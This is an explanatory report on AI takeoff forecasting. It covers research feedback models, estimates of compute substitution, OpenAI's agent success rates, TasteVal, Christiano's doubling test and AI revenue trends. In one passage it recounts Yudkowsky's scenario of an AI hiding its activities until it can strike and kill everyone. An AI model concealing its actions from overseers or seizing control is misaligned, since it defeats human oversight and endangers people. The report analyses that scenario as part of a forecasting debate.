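In 2026 Davidson and three co-authors extended the model to several technologies that improve each other. Suppose a 1% rise in the efficiency of either software or hardware increases its own yearly gain by 0.8% and the other's by 0.3%. Neither would accelerate alone, because 0.8 is less than 1, but together they would, because the combined figure is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. In general, the combined figure is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of all such effects. Weak feedback in software is therefore not enough to rule out acceleration in the wider economy, although feedback that requires new factories will be slower.

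Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether acceleration can sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient software. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. They calculate that this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, though the figure has been rising.

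This is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the 9% has no uncertainty interval. The threshold is inversely proportional to the return to research. If the true return were twice the assumed return, the threshold would drop to 7.5%, below the 9%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. The returns in the table differ by even more than that, a factor of 2.5.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

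AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and more AI labour may be of little use without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu combine labour and research computing power with the CES formula that Hanson used to join his growth modes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. With computing power fixed, it determines the exponent that finally governs progress:

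| σ | B |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ − β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ − β, where γ is computing power's share of research spending |
| Below 1 | −β |

If σ is below 1, fixed computing power eventually caps research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are, and progress slows as it would with a fixed human staff. Even a σ of 1 makes an explosion much harder. If computing power accounts for two thirds of spending, the tenfold growth in the last row of the earlier table gives a B of −0.14 instead of 0.52.

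Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what companies bought as prices changed. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs increases computing power per employee by σ%. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first regression gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34, 95% interval roughly 1.9 to 3.3), so labour could easily replace computing power.

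Their second regression used the number of experiments near the size of the newest models instead of raw computing power. It estimated σ at −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18, which gives an interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.2. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the interval includes zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

Both answers come from the growing share of the companies' budgets that went to computing power. The first regression uses the price of computing power, which fell relative to wages, so the companies appear to have been replacing labour with it. The second uses the price of a full-sized experiment, which rose relative to wages because models grew so quickly. The companies still spent more on experiments, as they would if labour could not replace them.

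Even the first estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data since 2020, and to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold for whether an explosion is plausible.

The data are also coarse. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. A constant error in the ratio would not change σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would. The second regression is especially vulnerable to this because it in effect assumes that the number of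 full-sized experiments never changed.

A σ slightly below 1 would also allow a large, temporary acceleration. Under the CES formula, with computing power starting at two thirds of spending, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort about 30-fold if σ is 0.89, but only 1.5-fold if σ is 0.5. The second regression, with σ near zero, implies almost no gain. The size of the cap on research effort therefore matters as much as whether there is one.

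### Generation time and the path to infinity

Under the power law used so far, any B greater than zero leads to infinity at a finite date, as in Roodman's model of world output. Ord shows that this depends on the form of the equation. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but A remains finite at every date. The same is true of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30%, and so on. Rising growth rates alone therefore do not show that growth is hyperbolic.

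The equation also treats feedback as continuous, but a company has to design, train and deploy an AI system before the system can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If each round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so A cannot become infinite in that time.

A true singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. Rounds that start at one year and halve each time add up to two years, so even a fixed gain in each round is enough to reach infinity in that time.

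Suppose each round doubles A, the first round takes six months, and every later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into 60 months, so A becomes infinite by the end of that period. If every round must take at least one month, the first 17 rounds don't change. They take 50 months, and A grows 131,000-fold. After that, A doubles once a month and never becomes infinite.

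Such a minimum gives the forecast something that Roodman's hyperbola lacks, a doubling time at which growth settles for a while:

doubling time = shortest generation time / log₂(gain per round)

If each one-month round quadrupled A instead of doubling it, the doubling time would be half a month. Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth would start at the exponential rate of human research, accelerate as the rounds got shorter, settle into a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally level off. Nobody knows the shortest possible round or the gain it would bring, so the formula does not give a specific doubling time.

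Generation time is still worth measuring. A doubling time combines the length of a generation with its gain, and the two can't be separated using a capability trend alone. Quadrupling capability every two months produces the same trend as doubling it every month. Companies know when their training runs begin and end, so generation times are much easier to define than intelligence. Ord suggests requiring companies to report these times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

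The feedback loops in AI research vary greatly in length. An AI system might redesign the software around a model in seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. The shortest loops affect only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. An average across all the loops would therefore be misleading.

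Whether a singularity is coming depends on the whole future path of growth, so measuring B, the returns over a limited stretch, more precisely would not settle it. But AI progress could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further feedback, a decade of progress would happen every year.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how often coding agents complete the tasks the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

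A success rate cannot keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. The odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no such ceiling:

- in March, 0.23 / 0.77 = 0.30
- in October, 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85

The odds rose by a factor of 2.85 in seven months, which is 1.51 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. For the longer tasks, the same calculation gives a doubling every 3.8 months.

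Neither figure shows that the odds grow exponentially, because an exponential can fit any two points exactly, and so can many other curves. Each curve in the table passes through both figures for two- to four-hour tasks.

| Curve | Success in May 2027 | Success in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds grow by a constant percentage | 71% | 87% |
| Success rate rises in a straight line | 69% | 92% |
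| Success rate grows by a constant percentage | 92% | 184%, which is impossible |
| Success rate levels off at 50% | 49% | 50% |

A third point in May would rule out some of these, but the first two curves would be only two percentage points apart.

The tasks also change from month to month, unlike those in a fixed test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the series, found that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level work as the agents improved. This shift could hide some of the progress within each band. The sample excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, and an AI classifier judged which of the rest succeeded. In the six months before that report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

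Still, the figures come from real work, and they imply much shorter time horizons than benchmark results do. Fitting METR's success curve to the two October figures, using the midpoint of each band, gives a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's tasks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison of levels is less informative about growth. The same rough fit to the March figures gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes, which implies that OpenAI's internal horizon had a doubling time of about five months.

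### Choosing experiments

An AI system that writes code well may still waste computing power on uninformative experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure how well a model chooses experiments, apart from how well it carries them out. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. A run ends once it has used one H100 chip for 40 hours, or after 120 hours in total.

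Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0) after that. A test for a change in trend placed the break at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so the faster trend is based on less than a year of releases.

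The models' final scores show no such break. Measured against the experts' results, with a simple starting solution counted as zero, they doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with an interval from 8.4 to 29.8. At that rate, they rise only about 15% in the three months the multiplier takes to double. The two trends are compatible because progress within a run slows down, so a modest improvement in the result can correspond to many hours of computing. A forecaster who needs to know how good the resulting AI systems will be should also consider the slower trend.

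The tasks also suit AI unusually well, because every experiment gets a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell to 49% and 40% of their previous values. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The similar drops suggest that messier work may lower the multiplier's level more than its growth rate, but two models provide little evidence about a trend.

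A classifier found nothing fundamentally new in 540 of the models' final submissions or in about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. Every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the result reflects the 40-hour tasks as much as the AI. However, an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and a larger budget would probably have improved the model's results.

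*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found much weaker evidence of good judgment than TasteVal did when models had to rank experiments before seeing any results. Six models proposed 415 experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing, and three AI auditors judged 194 of the proposals sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than taking the first experiment on the list. TasteVal lets a model learn from each result before choosing again, which may explain much of the difference. Neither study tests how well models choose which problem to work on.

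### From faster research to faster progress

Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into two existing forecasting models, and call the results naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Model, better choice of experiments alone can make AI progress accelerate without limit. Their estimate raised the probability of this from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that the three-month trend continues, that it holds at the scale of the leading companies, and that skill at choosing problems improves just as quickly.

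In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress is self-sustaining under the new estimate for most of the plausible range of returns to better researchers. But this requires AI to direct every experiment and none of the research budget to go to people. If a third of the budget still goes to people, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range. If experiments also take more than about 30% of the budget, it isn't self-sustaining anywhere in the range. Experiments probably already take more than that, given how much AI companies spend on computing power.

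A large gain in one part of research can also have little effect on the whole. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, overall efficiency does not quite double, and further gains in that process add almost nothing. They expect growth spurts of this kind, in which progress accelerates until the neglected part becomes the bottleneck.

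OpenAI reported that in October its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports the same contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. Yet OpenAI wrote in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of activity, because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate would hold it back. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had far more computing power than the year before.

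Cunningham and colleagues add that AI progress could accelerate only in the narrow skills that improve algorithms. Software efficiency might then explode while broader abilities and the economy grew much more slowly. This seems most likely where broader progress depends on data or judgment that faster algorithms cannot supply.

The most direct evidence of pass-through would be an acceleration in AI capabilities, such as the twofold one METR estimated at Anthropic. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a one-time jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. The jump could come from model size alone, leaving a smaller acceleration for AI-assisted research to explain.

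nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation for the steeper slope. In November 2026 the blogger argued that the twofold speed-up of 2024 in Epoch AI's index came from OpenAI's models and their new reinforcement learning for reasoning, when coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, so the company may simply have made the same improvement a year later. Each company has had one such acceleration so far, and the industry as a whole has not sped up fourfold.

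If AI-assisted research caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time, because its researchers now use coding agents heavily too. If it does not, reinforcement learning becomes the more likely cause.

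## AI revenue and a test of smooth against sudden takeoff

A new growth mode is a change in world output, and AI research could speed up a great deal before output did. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test based only on world output. A takeoff is slow if output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. Christiano's "slow" and "fast" mean smooth and sudden, and don't describe the final growth rate.

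The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. If it only had to end before the one-year doubling ended, almost any takeoff would pass. Output that doubles within a single year has also at least doubled over the four years ending with that year, unless it shrank over the first three.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same test to history, looking for times when output doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years. It relies mostly on De Long's estimates and finds two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The Industrial Revolution is not such a case. A sudden takeoff would therefore have a precedent in the spread of farming,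 but the figures for that period are the least reliable in the series.

### Whether output would show anything in time

Yudkowsky expects no four-year doubling. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he wrote that he mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. If the AI then consumed the solar system in a few days, that could count as the first one-year doubling.

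He had several reasons for expecting output to stay on trend. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads long after the cars work, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little when approval takes most of the time. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, but it might strike once it could hide everything. Its developers might also keep quiet about abilities that would attract unwelcome attention. Some abilities are worth little until they are complete. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the *Flyer*, but none of them was a working airplane that just flew more slowly.

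*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the last point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When its IQ rises from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper, but when it rises from 66 to 200 at the same rate, society changes completely.

The argument from regulation looks weaker now than it did in 2021, at least for work done on a computer, since AI companies have sold a great deal of such work without waiting for regulatory approval. We can't test the argument from concealment with output figures, because output would be unchanged whether an AI was weak or was strong and hiding.

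Christiano gave about a 30% chance of a fast takeoff when he proposed the test, and later raised this to 40–50% in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. That post argues that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on total output until just before it transformed the economy. But Christiano put nearly all of his probability of a fast takeoff on cases close to the boundary, and less than 10% on anything like the abrupt change Yudkowsky describes. The two still disagree about what the last few years before a takeoff would look like, even where both expect the test to fail.

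Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes takeoff in capabilities, or what AI could do, from takeoff in impact, or what AI actually does once people deploy it. This dispute tends to conflate the two. Davidson measures capabilities takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Even if progress is continuous, he gives about a 15% chance that this takes less than a year and about a 60% chance that it takes less than five. Christiano's test measures impact, so slow deployment could delay both doublings or remove the gap between them.

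### A small, fast sector in an old economy

In Hanson's account, a new growth mode starts as a small part of the old economy and grows much faster than the rest. This lets us turn Christiano's test into a limit on the new part's doubling time.

Suppose the old part grows 3% a year, the new part multiplies by G each year, and total output is their sum. Measure both at the moment the first one-year doubling begins, and set the old part to 1 and the new part to x. A year later, total output has doubled:

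1.03 + G × x = 2 × (1 + x), so x = 0.97 / (G − 2)

Four years before that moment, the old part was 1/1.03⁴, or 0.888, and the new part was x/G⁴. In the borderline case, output has just completed a four-year doubling:

1 + x = 2 × (0.888 + x/G⁴)

Solving the two equations gives G = 3.23, a doubling time of 7.1 months. If the new part doubles faster than that, the one-year doubling begins too soon and the takeoff is sudden.

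| Doubling time of the new part | New part when the one-year doubling begins, as a share of the old part | Growth of total output in the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months | 9% | 1.23-fold |
| 5.4 months | 36% | 1.53-fold |
| 7.1 months | 79% | 2.0-fold |
| 9 months | 187% | 3.1-fold |
| 12 months or more | never begins | |

The last row follows from the formula for x. A total can't double in a year if neither of its parts more than doubles.

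The first row is close to what Yudkowsky describes, without any concealment or regulation. Output grows 23% in four years, compared with 13% without the new sector. A year before the one-year doubling begins, the new sector is less than 1% of the economy. Someone watching only world output would get very little warning, even though the new sector would have been doubling every 3.3 months for years.

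Christiano's own rule of thumb is that AI output can at most triple each year, which is a doubling time of 7.6 months. His rule ignores growth in the old part. If the old part grew 5% a year instead of 3%, the threshold would be 6.7 months, so the assumed growth rate makes little difference.

Whether growth counts as smooth or sudden depends much more on which pair of doublings one picks. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should also come before the first two-year doubling. In the same model, growth passes this test only if the new sector doubles no faster than about every 13 months. A sector that doubled every ten months would therefore pass the four-year test and fail the eight-year one.

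### Complements and changing growth rates

Adding the two parts assumes that AI replaces human work without making it more valuable. In practice, human and AI work often depend on each other. Christiano thinks even modest complementarity would slow a takeoff significantly. He gives perhaps a 30% chance that one form of complementarity, in which AI does short tasks and people do long ones, would be enough for a clearly slow takeoff. A reader replied that complementarity is low enough to ignore, but agreed that a slow takeoff would otherwise be likely.

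Hanson's formula for joining growth modes gives an idea of the size of the effect. The lower its power a, the more the old and new parts support each other. Repeating the calculation with the old part still growing 3% a year gives these thresholds:

| Power a | Fastest doubling time that passes the test |
|---|---|
| 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the move to farming | 10.5 months |
| 1, a plain sum | 7.1 months |
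| 0.5 | 4.4 months |
| 0.094, Hanson's estimate for the move to industry | 1.0 month |

If AI joins the economy the way industry did, it could double almost every month and still produce a smooth takeoff. Even then, the doubling time of about two weeks that Hanson forecasts would be too short for a smooth takeoff. These figures are rough, because the two parts add up to the total only when the power is 1.

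The new part's growth rate may also change as it grows, which matters even more. If the new part is now a thousandth of the economy, which is about right for AI revenue, it must double nine or ten times before the whole economy can begin a one-year doubling. Small changes in the growth rate at each doubling therefore add up.

- If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the threshold for today's doubling time is 2.6 months.
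- If every doubling takes equally long, it is 7.1 months.
- If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it is 22 months.

A sector that doubles every five months today could therefore end in a smooth takeoff or a very sudden one. The outcome depends on the trend in its growth rate, which would be hard to detect from a few quarters of data.

Christiano gives reasons for expecting a change in either direction. Capital, including computers for training and experiments, will grow more slowly than the supply of AI labour. Investment is also driving much of today's growth, and companies can't keep multiplying it once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. In the other direction, AI systems may mostly work on AI research, where few people work. In that case, AI equivalent to millions of workers, not billions, would be enough to speed up AI progress. The value of each additional AI system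 may also rise as the systems improve.

### What two companies' revenue implies

Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would bring in before it transformed the economy. He considered a slow takeoff very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars first. At the time, he guessed that AI revenue was in the billions and growing two- to fourfold a year.

Short revenue series are now available for two companies. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's nearly tripled over the same year, while *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026), from a Chinese outlet, gives a factor of 2.6. The table below shows doubling times calculated from such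 figures, and its last column compares them with the 7.1-month threshold for a plain sum.

| Revenue | Growth | Doubling time | If it continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, year to the third quarter | 12-fold | 3.3 months | sudden |
| Anthropic, second quarter | 144% | 2.3 months | sudden |
| Anthropic, third quarter | 47% | 5.4 months | sudden |
| OpenAI, year to the third quarter | nearly 3-fold | 7.6 months | smooth |
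| OpenAI, the same year, lower figure | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months | smooth |
| OpenAI, third quarter | nearly 50% | 5.2 months | sudden |

OpenAI falls above or below the threshold depending on whether its growth is measured over a year or over the last quarter. The two companies' combined revenue grew a little more than fivefold in the year, a doubling time of about five months, which is faster than Christiano's guess.

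Growth appears to have slowed in the latest figures. *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the second quarter's $11.6 billion leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. Quarterly revenue therefore rose by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter but only $5.4 billion in the third. The increase shrank in dollars as well as in percentage terms, as it would on a logistic curve past its midpoint. Two increases are far too few to establish that revenue is following such a curve, and price cuts explain part of the change. Anthropic says the cuts reduced the third quarter's revenue growth by about $600 million. Without them, the doubling time would have been 5.0 months instead of 5.4, and the increase would still have been smaller than the second quarter's.

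OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent sales scaled to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that this was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also connects the slowdown with the company's newest model. Two months is too short a period to show that growth has ended.

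Quarterly revenue will be slow to reveal such a pause. If OpenAI's sales stayed at $50 billion a year throughout the fourth quarter, it would report $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third. That would look like a doubling time of nine months, even though sales had not grown since September. Sales were rising during the third quarter, so its total understates the annual rate they had reached by the end of September.

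### Why revenue is a poor measure of the new sector

World output counts value added, which is a business's sales minus what it buys from other businesses. What Anthropic pays other companies for computing is therefore part of their value added, not its own. In the third quarter, Anthropic had operating costs of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its value added was roughly what it paid its staff plus the wear on its equipment, less that loss. Chip makers and data centres also belong in an AI sector, but adding their revenue to Anthropic's would count the same computing twice.

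Revenue can also understate growth in AI output. When a company cuts its prices, customers may get far more work done for the same money, without any increase in revenue. Statistical offices try to correct for falling prices when they calculate growth in world output, so a fair comparison would need to measure AI output at constant prices.

Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic also doesn't represent the whole AI sector. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic raises Anthropic's revenue but not the total, and OpenAI's recent recovery came partly from aggressive price cuts. The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels, as 金融界 explains. This difference affects the level of combined revenue more than its growth, unless the share of sales through partners is changing.

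AI revenue may also replace other revenue. The threshold calculation assumes that the old part keeps growing 3% a year whatever the new part does. If a company stops paying a translation agency and buys AI translation for a tenth of the price, AI revenue rises while spending on translation falls. The workers and money this frees can produce something else, but that may take years.

Finally, a young company's growth rate is a poor guide to its growth rate several doublings later. Every company that has multiplied its revenue by twelve in a year has eventually slowed down, usually long before it was large compared with the world economy. If Anthropic's revenue kept doubling every 3.3 months, it would pass $100 trillion a year, roughly today's world output, in less than three years.

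Even mild slowing would change the result of the test. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, the threshold for a sector of AI's present size would be 2.6 months, and every estimate in the revenue table would pass except Anthropic's for the second quarter. Anthropic's doubling time more than doubled between the second quarter and the third.

### From a thousandth of world output to a tenth

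The two companies' combined revenue in the third quarter was $27 billion, or $108 billion a year. That is about 0.11% of world output, if world output is $100 trillion. Their true share is smaller, because world output is now somewhat higher and value added is lower than revenue. Including other AI companies would raise the sector's share.

The next table shows how long this revenue would take to reach 10% of total output if the rest of the economy grew 3% a year.

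| Doubling time | Time to reach 10% of output |
|---|---|
| 2.3 months | 1.3 years |
| 3.3 months | 1.9 years |
| 5.4 months | 3.1 years |
| 7.6 months | 4.4 years |
| 12 months | 7.0 years |
| 24 months | 14.6 years |

If the first doubling took 5.4 months and each later one took 10% longer than the one before, the total time would be 4.2 years instead of 3.1. An error in the starting share matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true share were half as large, the time in each row would increase by only about one doubling time.

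World output would show the effect somewhat earlier. At a doubling time of five months, AI revenue would add about half a percentage point to world growth in the first year, which economists could easily mistake for ordinary variation. In the second year it would add about 2.4 points, nearly doubling the usual rate. This assumes each dollar of revenue adds a dollar of output, so the real effect could be much smaller. If the recent pace continued, national accounts should still start to show the effect by about 2028, unless AI mainly replaced existing output.

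### Better series to watch

Value added in the whole AI sector, at constant prices, would be the closest match to the test. It would have to include data centres, chip making and the AI work companies do for themselves, and count each part once. Companies that train and use their own AI systems don't report internal sales, so their spending on AI might be a useful substitute. Spending would also show whether investment was nearing a limit. Anthropic has already committed to spending about $895 billion, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

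Computing capacity is easier to count than revenue and doesn't depend on accounting rules. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year implies a doubling time of 7.0 months, almost exactly at the threshold. But chips are an input, and better software gets more work out of each one, while the value of that work may fall as AI becomes plentiful. Christiano thinks a measure based on computing power may be more stable than revenue, and economic value could accelerate even if computing power did not.

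Robot output would help show whether growth was spreading beyond software. Companies could sell ever more AI services while farms, building sites and factories worked much as before, which would hold back growth in total output. A useful series would record the value robots add at constant prices and the share of the work of making new robots that robots do. If robots did nearly all of that work, the physical part of a new growth mode could double no faster than robots could build an equal number of new robots.

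Even with good data, the result could depend on how statisticians value AI research. Christiano expects some reasonable measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one. If AI systems spent most of their time improving AI, the value of that work would lie mainly in future output, and statisticians would have to decide how much of that value to count before the output arrived.
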